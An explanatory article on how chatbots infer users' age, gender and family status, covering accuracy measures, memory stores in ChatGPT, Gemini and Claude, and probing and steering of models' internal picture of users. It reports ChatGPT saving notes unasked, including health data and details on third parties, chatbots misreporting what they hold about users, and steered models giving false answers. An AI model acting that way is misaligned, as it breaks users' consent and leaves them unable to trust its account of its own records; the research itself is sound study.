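# Inferring age, gender and family status from chatbot conversations: accuracy, consent and harm

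## What it means for a chatbot to guess who you are

Attribute inference means predicting a personal characteristic, such as age or gender, from what someone writes or does. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are well suited to it because people tell them a great deal, and because the large language models behind them have learned from huge amounts of text which words different kinds of people tend to use.

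In an invented conversation, someone asks a chatbot for a running plan and writes, "I'm 34 and haven't run since spring." They say the long run has to be early on Sunday, before the little one wakes up, and that they can't run on Thursdays because Sam works nights. Later they ask for a stretch for a sore back, which they blame on lifting the car seat.

This user has stated their age, but not their gender or whether they have a partner or children. Their age is a disclosed fact, and anything a system concludes about the other three is an inferred fact. The evidence for these inferences varies widely. The user probably has a small child at home, though "the little one" might be a nephew who stays at weekends. Sam could be a partner, a sister or a flatmate. The user's words contain no evidence of gender, but a system that has to give an answer can still guess, for instance by treating car seats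 as something women mention. If the user had not given their age, the child would still have suggested an adult of roughly 20 to 45.

Software that turns chats into profiles can blur the line between what a user said and what the model inferred. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of how models adapt to individual users, includes a prompt that tells a model to list a user's attributes with a confidence score for each. Facts the user stated outright score 0.9 or more, but so do facts that are "very clear". Clear implications score from 0.6, and speculation can score as low as 0.1. The prompt also requires a short reason, which helps, because a score of 0.9 alone doesn't show whether the user mentioned having a child or the model inferred it.

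People seldom state their age or gender outright. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used a language model to sort 1.24 million messages. The model flagged 34.5% of them as containing personal information, a generous count because it was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves. Only 4% of the flagged messages fell under family life and relationships, 1.5% under age and 0.3% under gender, which means gender was the main disclosure in about one message in a thousand overall.

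### Why months of conversation are different

A search query is a few words typed to find something, and a social media post is longer but written for an audience. People talking to a chatbot explain their circumstances so that the answer will fit, and they do it again the next week about something else. They do this only slightly less over time. In the average history that Zaman and Garimella examined, 52% of the flagged messages came in the first half and 48% in the second.

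Small remarks can also reveal more than the writer intended. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of attribute inference with language models, describes a public forum comment about waiting at a nasty intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. A long chat history may contain hundreds of such remarks, and a system can check each against the others.

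### Why anyone wants the guess

One reason to infer a user's age is to protect minors. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates which accounts belong to people under 18 and gives those accounts extra protections. The 2011 paper *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* had the same motive and set out to detect adults posing as adolescents in short chat messages. It included gender because most offenders are men, so a mismatch between the gender on a profile and the gender inferred from the writing might be a warning sign.

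A chatbot may also guess who a user is to personalise its answers, which means changing them according to facts the system holds or guesses about that person. A running plan for someone of 34 should differ from one for someone of 70. Few people want to repeat their age every time, which is part of the appeal of memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. This is a good argument for keeping facts that users disclose, but a weaker one for guessing, since a chatbot can ask for the facts it needs.

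When OpenAI tested advertisements in ChatGPT, it matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Users who turn off ad personalisation still see ads, but OpenAI then uses only the current chat to choose them, according to one of its help pages. A conversation's topic can still be a proxy for age or gender, standing in for the characteristic because the two tend to go together. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found that conversation topics do this to some extent. An advertiser can therefore reach mostly women, or mostly parents, without anyone recording users' gender or family status.

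Anyone judging such a system has to ask whether the guess is right, whether the user agreed to it, and whom it hurts. A correct guess can still be made without consent and cause harm. Suppose a system infers that the runner is a mother. If she is, she never offered the fact and may not want it to shape what appears on a screen she shares with colleagues. If the runner is a father, he may get a plan for recovering from childbirth. Zaman and Garimella describe both harms, exposure when the model guesses correctly and misattribution when it doesn't, so a more accurate system would misattribute traits to fewer people but expose more of them.

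### How to score a guess

Researchers score guesses against ground truth, the answers they treat as correct, which usually come from a survey of users. Staab and colleagues had no survey, so they read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer, including sex for 311 people and age for 149. Their main result, 85% of attributes guessed correctly on the first attempt, therefore covers people whose attributes a careful human reader could already infer.

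The other measures are easiest to explain with an invented example of 100 users, 70 men and 30 women. Those shares are the base rates, meaning how common each group is before any guessing. One system always answers "man" without reading the conversations, and another reads them before it guesses.

| | Always guess "man" | Guess from the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled "man" | 70 | 65 |
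| Men labelled "woman" | 0 | 5 |
| Women labelled "woman" | 0 | 15 |
| Women labelled "man" | 30 | 15 |
| Share of all guesses that are right | 70% | 80% |
| Precision for "woman" | none to score | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Recall for "woman" | 0 of 30 = 0% | 15 of 30 = 50% |
| F1 score for "woman" | 0 | 0.60 |

Always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time in this example but identifies none of the women. This 70% is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. A system's accuracy means little unless it beats this baseline. The system that reads the conversations is right 80% of the time, ten points above the baseline.

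Precision is the share of people given a label who fit it. The system labelled 20 people as women and 15 of them were, so its precision is 75%. The other five, who were labelled wrongly, are false positives. Recall is the share of people who fit the label that the system identified. It identified 15 of the 30 women, so its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system that labelled only one of the 30 women, and did so correctly, would still have a low score.

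Researchers often average the F1 scores of all groups into one figure, which depends on how they weight the groups. Always guessing "man" gets 0.58 if each group counts according to its size, but 0.41 if men and women count equally.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same system, with the same error rates, is used on 100 users of whom only 10 are women, it finds 5 of them and mislabels about 6 of the 90 men as women. Precision drops from 75% to about 44% because there are fewer women to find and more men to mislabel. The same effect occurs with any small group, including minors.

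The invented system resembles a real one. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their demographics, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, guess the gender of 1,057 people from the rest. Of the people it labelled as women, 76% were women, and it correctly identified 50% of the women in the group.

These measures allow a rough estimate of how much a long history adds. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a more recent and stronger model than Llama, a single conversation per guess. It got gender right 58.6% of the time, against a majority baseline of 49.8%, and age 50.5% of the time, below the baseline of 52.8%. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama had whole histories and reached an average F1 of 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the largest group. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different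 people and age brackets. Better evidence comes from within Zaman and Garimella's data. When Llama settled on the right gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's messages, but for age it typically needed 70%.

Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches for 212 of the Indian volunteers. Compared with the searches, the chats were better for inferring age (0.54 against 0.44) and marginally worse for inferring gender (0.88 against 0.90).

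### Before chatbots

Long before large language models, researchers were guessing authors' age and gender from their writing, a task called author profiling. *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (Chen, Roth and Falenska, 2024) traces the first automated attempt to 2002. Blogs soon supplied millions of words from people who had given their age and gender. *Mining the Blogosphere*, by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, used word frequencies in 19,320 blogs from 2004 to identify gender correctly for 80.5% of bloggers and age group for 77.4%. The task was made easier by balancing men and women and leaving out everyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32, who were near the borders between age groups. *An Exploration of Observable Features Related to Blogger Age* (Burger and Henderson, 2006) included such people and tried to separate bloggers under 18 from the rest. Its best classifier made only a few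 percent fewer errors than always guessing "18 and over". More text per person helped. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) used about 4,100 words each from 75,000 Facebook users, 62% of them women, and reached 91.9% accuracy for gender. Accuracy tends to fall when a classifier is tested on a different kind of text. When Chen and colleagues trained their best classifier on online conversations and tested it on blogs, it got gender right 69% of the time, against 79% for one trained on blogs. When trained on blogs and tested on conversations, it got 55% right, where a coin toss would get 50%.

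### What two categories leave out

Nearly all of this work scores gender as male or female, often because the data include no other categories. The platform through which Zaman and Garimella found their volunteers, for example, recorded only those two, a limit they acknowledge. Sometimes researchers choose the restriction themselves. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of profiling people from their writing, uses a prompt that permits only "male" or "female" and rules out "Unknown", even where there is no direct evidence. It is also unclear which attribute the prompt is meant to capture, since it uses the word "sex" but lists pronouns and stated identity among the best evidence. Neplenbroek and colleagues, by contrast, included "non-binary" among their model's possible answers.

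A system that can only label users as male or female makes errors that its reported accuracy may not include. If two non-binary people were added to the 100 invented users, the system would mislabel both. But if the researchers excluded them because neither label fits, the reported accuracy would stay at 80%.

X, formerly Twitter, assigns a gender to users who have not given one. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) asked such users to look up their label and judge it. The label was wrong for 7% of men, 13% of women and 40% of the 86 respondents whom the researchers classed as not cisgender. The last figure is uncertain because the group is small and everyone in the survey came from one recruitment site, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. People with a wrong label also felt more negatively about being unable to remove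 it, with 68% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer.

Adding a third label for non-binary people would not be enough to identify them reliably, because they do not all write alike. In French, adjectives and participles often show the speaker's gender. *Characterizing non-binary French* (Flesch and Burnett, 2025) found that some non-binary writers use non-binary forms, some mix feminine and masculine, and some keep to one grammatical gender. A system that relies on grammar would, with high confidence, put writers who keep to one gender in the wrong category.

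## Finding where a system keeps facts about its users

When a user tells a chatbot "I'm 34", the text of that conversation contains the user's age. The system may also keep it in a note the chatbot wrote for later use, in a summary of everything the user has discussed, and in an estimate of whether the account belongs to an adult. Each copy is kept for its own length of time and has its own controls, so deleting one can leave the others in place. A reviewer has to find every copy before checking whether the facts are right or whether the user agreed to have them kept.

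A practical way to search is to start with what users enter in their settings and end with what they are least likely to see. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, covers most of this. Its separate pages on age prediction and advertising explain how facts enter the last two stores.

| Store | How a fact enters | How long it lasts | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
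| Account fields | The user gives a name or writes custom instructions | Until the user changes it | The entry, in settings |
| Current conversation | The user types it or uploads a file | Until the user deletes the chat | The words, but not what the model concludes from them |
| Saved memories | The user asks, or ChatGPT saves it unasked | Until the user deletes it, plus up to 30 days in logs | A list of separate notes |
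| Summary built from past chats | A background process picks it out | It changes as ChatGPT updates the summary | The main points |
| Connected sources | The user connects an app such as Gmail | Until the user disconnects the app, though old chats keep what they used | The source itself, and sometimes a sign that an answer drew on it |
| Separate classifiers | Software estimates it from conversations and account signals | The memory page gives no period | The memory page describes no way to view it |
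| Advertising topics | Software matches ads to chats and to past ad clicks | The memory page gives no period | The memory page describes no way to view them |

Account fields can indirectly reveal a user's gender, age group and family ties. ChatGPT may use the name on the account in its answers, and a first name is often a strong hint of gender. Parents can link a teenager's account to their own to manage its settings, and the link shows that the user is a minor and who the parent or guardian is.

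Connected sources, such as email, bring in facts that other people wrote. The runner never explained who Sam is, but an email from a nursery addressed to both of them would make it fairly clear. If the runner later disconnects the email account, ChatGPT can no longer read it, but conversations that already used the email remain unchanged.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as accounts into adults and minors. Its output may be just a label or score attached to the account, so a user could read every saved memory without finding it. OpenAI can still use some past context after a user turns memory off, under a limited exception for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. Within the current conversation, the model's internal numbers can encode a guess about the user that never appears in the text.

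### ChatGPT's memory, old and new

ChatGPT's memory has changed twice since its launch, and most of the research describes the original design. In April 2024 OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of short notes about the user. If the runner was using that version, the model could add a note such as "User is 34 and is getting back into running" to the list during the conversation. In later conversations the system could pass the notes to the model along with the new question, so a request for dinner ideas might produce meals for a runner. The note stayed on the list, unchanged, until the user deleted it, even if they had deleted the conversation it came from. Two years later it would still give the runner's age as 34.

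Stale notes were one of the problems OpenAI set out to fix. In April 2025, ChatGPT had already begun to draw on past chats as well as the list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current design in June 2026, is named after a background process that goes through many conversations and writes up what seems useful, without waiting for the user to ask. This process used to supplement the saved notes, but the new memory is built on it.

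The resulting summary updates itself. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip once the date has gone by. The same process could take a pregnancy that a user disclosed in spring and infer a baby by winter.

Users can inspect this memory in two places, and neither is complete. The memory summary page gives a high-level view, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the page does not display individually. A Sources panel can appear below an answer to show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it, but the panel may not list everything that did. Some users can switch back to the older list and read or delete each note separately.

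To fully remove the fact about the child from ChatGPT, the runner has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and every other chat or file that mentions the child, and disconnect any app that contains the information. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to mention the child but doesn't delete the source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but keeps past chats, so ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the runner turns memory back on.

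A temporary chat avoids much of this work because it creates no memories. It can still use existing memories unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat before starting. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and ChatGPT can learn from it.

### Gemini and Claude

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data that Google collects, so the data includes what Google's software writes about users as well as what users write themselves. Gemini can also draw on many other sources, including Search and YouTube history and, on a phone, contacts and call logs. It can take a user's general location from the home or work address in their Google account.

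Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Eligible users can read and correct a memory summary, much as in ChatGPT. When an answer uses connected apps, Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to explain which information it drew on. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, while OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for that purpose.

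Facts can also move from one company's chatbot to another's. Google's *Make the switch* describes an import tool for people switching to Gemini. The user pastes a prompt into their old chatbot, which summarizes what it knows about them, and then the user pastes that summary into Gemini. Google's examples of transferable facts include a sibling's name and where the user grew up. The transfer can hide where a fact came from. If ChatGPT had wrongly inferred that the runner was a mother, the summary would carry the mistake into Gemini, where it would look like something the user had said.

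Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also saves facts about users with or without being asked, and it keeps a separate memory for each project. Outside projects, ordinary chats share a memory with Cowork, a product for handing Claude longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Anthropic presents this as a convenience because users won't have to tell Claude again who their manager is. But a remark about childcare in a chat could also be available when the user asks for a work memo.

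Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Gemini's use of past chats was also on by default when Google introduced the setting in Canada. Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user turns on a separate setting, and it shows a notice each time it does so. It never stores some kinds of information, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Users can pause or reset Claude's memory, and Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* warns that a reset is permanent.

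This kind of documentation goes out of date quickly. As recently as March 2026, Anthropic described Claude's memory as focused on work and warned that it might not keep unrelated personal details imported from another chatbot. A reviewer should record the date of each page and recheck the page before relying on it.

### What ChatGPT wrote down

OpenAI's pages differ on how notes get onto ChatGPT's saved list. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes them as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The main memory page says ChatGPT also saves details that seem useful. Researchers could use the data that users download from ChatGPT, which used to include a record of each memory update, to check which description fits.

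Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected 2,050 of these updates from 80 people who donated their histories, 65 of whom had at least one. For each update, they searched the user's preceding message for wording such as "remember", "note that" or "save". They found it in only 84 messages, or 4%, so ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detected request. The search may have missed requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Ana", but two later analyses of a larger group, described below, also put explicit requests at 5% or less. OpenAI's app can show a notice when it saves something, which might make up for the lack of a request, but Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report that the notice did not always appear in their tests.

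Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the notes using definitions from EU law. It found personal data in 28% of the notes and special category data, such as health or religion, which EU law gives extra protection, in 7%. These labels are rough, since two of the researchers checked 100 notes by hand and agreed with the model only 74% of the time. EU law also defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which would arguably include every note attached to a named account. The 28% is better read as the share of notes that contain identifying details, such as a name or something about the user's economic or social position.

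The 65 people with memories had about 32 notes each on average, so even a kind of note that made up a small share of the total could appear for many of them. Personal data appeared in the notes of 91% of participants and special category data in those of 54%. Health information alone appeared for 35%. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

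The researchers also tested how closely the notes followed what users had said. On average, 84% of a note's words also appeared in the current conversation or in earlier memories. The researchers describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in the user's context, but the figure is a share of words, not of memories. When they compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap dropped to 47%. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, since "user has children" and "user has no children" differ by a single word.

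In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the same material. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Roughly three-quarters of the notes were therefore disclosed facts, and most of the rest went at least slightly beyond what the user had said. The test understates support for some notes that seemed unsupported because they came from uploaded files GPT-4o could not see. It could also overstate support, since earlier memories counted as evidence and one mistaken note could make a later one look well supported.

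Some of the inferences were small. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. Another asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, and ChatGPT noted a wish to improve "his energy levels". The pronoun also records a gender, though the user may have mentioned being a man elsewhere. A reviewer who searched a memory list only for words like "man" and "woman" would miss the pronoun.

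Nearly three-quarters of the 80 donors were men, and almost all were from the United States and Europe. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, by Garimella, examined a larger and more international set of 12,112 notes from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled the notes, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that needs some manual checking. About 65% of the notes recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Family details, such as marital status or children, appeared in 3.7%. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them.

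Garimella was more surprised by how much ChatGPT had saved about people other than the user. Notes that identified someone else made up only 5.8% of the total, but 205 users, or 27% of the group, had at least one. These notes included children's names and ages and the employers of users' spouses. ChatGPT's notes about the runner could mention Sam, who works nights, even if Sam had never used ChatGPT, and Sam would have no way of knowing. A few notes held sensitive information, including a database password that a student had typed while getting help with homework.

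Notes that are harmless individually can also identify a person when combined. A city, an employer and a spouse's first name may be enough. Among the 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of being identified from their notes as a whole, and 2.3% at high risk. This is why Garimella treats memory as more than another copy of the chats. Reading a short list of notes is a quicker way to learn about someone than reading years of conversations.

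Zaman and Hoque searched the memories of what appear to be the same 766 people for health information. They grouped the notes by conversation, which gave them 7,051 entries, and used Llama-3.3-70B to label them. It flagged 41% as containing health information, which is almost certainly too high. In 62% of the flagged entries, the main reason was an age, a gender or an occupation that the model treated as background to a medical question. The model also gave each entry a privacy score, with the lowest score meant for text with no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries scored higher than that, although the model had flagged 2,899, so at least 1,608 entries received contradictory labels. This is probably because the model was flagging ordinary mentions of someone's age or job. Those mentions still matter to a reviewer interested in demographics, and they were the main reason for flagging about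 a quarter of all the entries.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. As their examples suggest, a note about a persistent cough could stay in memory long after the cough has gone. But their totals provide little evidence that ChatGPT saved the riskiest details disproportionately. High-risk material made up 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

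All three analyses describe the older list of saved notes. The newer summary draws on many conversations, so it may retain more. Dash and colleagues tried to estimate what a broader memory would contain by having other models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on a much larger set of messages. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Part of that rise may come from how they chose the messages. They had dropped those in which GPT-4o found nothing personal, unless ChatGPT had saved a note from them.

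Zaman and Hoque believe that the data users download from ChatGPT no longer includes memory entries. If they are right, outside researchers cannot repeat these counts on the new design and must rely on a summary that OpenAI describes as incomplete.

### Why asking the chatbot is not enough

A quick way to check is to ask the chatbot, "What do you know about me?" OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, and newspapers have offered similar advice, as in The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). The answer may reveal a mistake that the user can correct, but it isn't a reliable audit because it can omit facts that the system holds and include others that it doesn't.

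A chatbot's answer about what it has stored on a user can miss facts because the model can report only what it has access to when it writes the answer. ChatGPT looks for context that seems relevant and does not search a user's whole history for every response. Information held by separate software, such as an age estimate or a record of which ads someone clicked, may never reach the model, so the reply could leave out the fact that determines how the service treats the user.

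A chatbot's answer about what it knows may include facts that were never stored, because the model may guess on the spot. Asked about the runner, it might say that she is a mother, based on her remark about the car seat, even though no note or summary said so. The user would reasonably conclude that the system had stored this. The exchange also becomes part of the chat history, so a system that builds memories from past chats could save the guess. A temporary chat that can read existing memories but cannot create new ones prevents this.

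A reviewer can learn more by planting facts in a test account, such as an invented name in the account settings, a child with an unusual name in a single chat, and a different child's name in a connected document. They can then ask what the system knows about them in several new temporary chats and compare the answers with the list of planted facts. If planted names are missing, the answers are incomplete, and any details that nobody planted are guesses. Deleting the original chat and asking again a few days later shows whether a copy survived elsewhere. This test finds only facts that appear in answers, so a reviewer needs the company's own records to find classifier scores and advertising data.

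## Reading the model's internal picture of the user

A chatbot can act on a guess about its user without stating it. In Portuguese, for example, many adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, so a chatbot that describes its user has to choose one. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) shows a conversation in which the user never stated a gender. ChatGPT addressed the user in the masculine until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to the feminine. The switch led Viégas and Wattenberg to ask whether ChatGPT had an internal model of the user's gender.

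If it did, the evidence would be in the numbers that a language model calculates as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on the earlier tokens. At the end of the runner's message, the list for the last token can reflect the Sunday runs, the little one and the car seat together. If that list differs consistently between men's and women's conversations, later layers can use the difference to choose the next word. The system calculates these numbers from the text as it goes, so there is no entry for the user to view or delete.

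### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a difference. It takes the numbers from one layer and calculates the probability that the user belongs to a particular group, such as women:

p(X) = σ(⟨X, θ⟩)

X is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available chat model, it contains 5,120 numbers. θ (theta) is a list of weights, one for each number in X. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where σ is sigma and e is about 2.718, turns that total, z, into a value between 0 and 1. This value is p(X), the estimated probability.

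Suppose the list had only three numbers, X = (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were θ = (0.8, 0.3, −1). The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the probe would estimate a 69% chance that the user is a woman.

To find the weights θ, researchers need conversations from users whose gender is known. They adjust θ until p(X) is high for women and low for everyone else, then test the probe on conversations they held back. Because the probe only multiplies and adds, it can do little computation itself, so a high score suggests that the numbers already contain the information in an accessible form, but does not show that the model uses it.

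### The first probes for chatbot users

Much of the work on chatbots' internal picture of their users builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers could not find a suitable collection of real chatbot conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write some. A typical instruction asked for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. The labels for the 13,900 resulting conversations came from these instructions, so they do not describe real people. The researchers also tried to include non-binary users, but dropped the category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

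To train the probes, they added the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and recorded Llama's internal activations at the final token. They did the same for age, education and socioeconomic status. On conversations held back from training, the best probes correctly identified age (in four bands) 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%.

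When asked directly for the user's gender, Llama declined in 88% of the conversations and answered correctly in only 10%. In one example, the model's middle layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. A chatbot's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that it has not inferred the trait.

The researchers also ran one check on text by real people, giving Llama five Reddit comments from each of 3,044 users who had indicated their gender on the site. With no further training, the gender probe reached 85% accuracy, with men and women weighted equally. Reddit comments are not chatbot conversations, but this result is harder to attribute to quirks of the models that wrote the training data.

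### Changing the number to see if the answer changes

A pattern can be present in a model's numbers without affecting what the model writes. Chen and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means altering the numbers while the model is producing its answer. They replaced the list of numbers x with x + Nv, where v is a direction taken from a probe's weights and N sets the size of the change. The directions came from a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message, just before the model answers. These probes were slightly less accurate than the first set, at 91% to 96%, but their directions worked better for steering.

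For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for instance one with the model pushed towards "female" and one towards "male", and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. GPT-4 was right for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status, and 100% on age and education, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

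The push could change facts as well as tone. In the version that Viégas and Wattenberg present, a user in Boston asks for the best way to get to Hawaii. Llama first answers that plenty of airlines offer direct or connecting flights. After the researchers push its internal value for socioeconomic status to "low", it answers that there are no direct flights from Boston. The question was the same both times, so at least one answer was false, and the user could not have known that the difference came from a guess about their socioeconomic status.

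These results show what happens when someone forces the value to change, but not how often an ordinary conversation moves it that far, and the researchers had picked questions that were likely to be sensitive. A direction labelled "wealthy" might also represent expensive things in general rather than the user's wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg tested this by comparing "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison with cheaper makes. They took the result as a sign that the probe responds to who the user is and not only to the words in the message, though the test covered only one attribute.

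### What 19 people saw on the dashboard

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings beside the chat. They asked 11 women and 8 men to use it while planning a trip, an exercise routine or a party outfit. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, including the early ones when the system had little information about the user, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

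The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so alike. All 19 had a degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, everyone belonged in the "adult" and "college and beyond" groups. Always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would then have been right about age and education every time and about gender for 11 of the 19, an average accuracy of 86%. Some participants stopped before the sixth turn, but always guessing the more common gender among the rest would still have given an average of at least 83%.

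The gap between men and women is based on few people, but the mistakes have a pattern. Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had said she enjoyed outdoor activities, and one had told the chatbot she didn't own any dresses. The probes also classified two of the three as having little schooling.

A reading could be wrong about the user and still accurately show what the chatbot has inferred. One man noticed that the dashboard had him down as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Someone checking a system for accuracy needs to know whether the reading matches the person, while someone looking for the cause of a strange reply needs to know whether it matches the inference the model is using.

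Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a picture of them, or that it was so accurate. Five found it uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants' average rating was 6.1 out of 7 for wanting to see the readings in future and 6.0 for wanting to be able to change them. Three users found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male, and one woman was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Whether a dashboard like this would work as a safeguard is a separate question from what the probes measure.

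### Counting words does almost as well

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of the probes' accuracy the wording of the conversations could explain. Garg trained a classifier on single words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same role-played conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Main probe | Probe used for steering | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
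| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

All four main probes scored within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and all four steering probes scored below it. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe on 480 conversations, so its two-point lead over the classifier is a difference of about ten conversations.

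The conversations were easy to classify because GPT-3.5 and Llama were instructed to reflect the user's attributes, and they did so in words that a simple classifier could pick up. The classifier scored 0.91 to 0.98 using only the user's side of the conversation. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its scores fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

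This undermines the step from "the probe is 94% accurate" to "the model has worked out the user's gender". A probe could score that well if Llama's numbers only preserved the wording of the conversation. Chen and colleagues had argued against this because accuracy generally rose in later layers. But the probe reads only one token, and the rise might just reflect how many layers it takes for clues from earlier words to reach that token.

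Garg says explicitly that the re-analysis does not show that Llama lacks a picture of its user. Information can be obvious from the wording and also be represented inside the model. To tell the two apart, researchers would need conversations in which the wording does not reveal the attribute. The Reddit check partly does this, but Garg did not calculate a wording score for it, so it is unclear how much of the 85% the wording alone could explain.

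Steering provides separate evidence that the model uses its representation of the user, because it does not depend on the accuracy of the probe. Chen and colleagues kept the user's words the same, changed the model's internal numbers, and got different answers from Llama. That result would stand even if the probes recovered no information beyond what was in the text. A wording classifier can recover a label from a conversation, but it provides no way to change Llama's answers. Garg's method measures only how well different sources predict a label, so it does not test whether the model uses what it represents.

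### Newer models and real conversations

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had earlier criticized the role-played data in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They argued that nobody could isolate the effect of stereotypes on the model, because the users in those conversations revealed their identities mostly through stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to vary stated identity and stereotypes separately. A simulated user either stated an identity or did not, then spent six rounds on neutral topics, such as bread, or stereotyped ones, such as beer for men.

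The researchers tried this on three newer open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. When the topics were neutral, all three largely retained what the user had stated, though OLMo's probe accuracy for age fell to 67% by the end. When the user had stated nothing, stereotyped topics shifted the readings, especially for gender and race. Stereotypes could also override a stated gender in all three models. In one example, a man talks about clothing design, and Gemma starts answering as if he were a woman. Steering the model back towards the identity the user had stated largely undid this.

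The users in that study were still simulated. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied real ones in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, using about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. They added about 31,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They didn't need a record of who the users were, and had none, because they wanted to know what the model would guess. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user was male, female or non-binary, and treated its answers as the correct ones. A high score therefore means that a probe predicted the model's guess, whether or not the guess was right.

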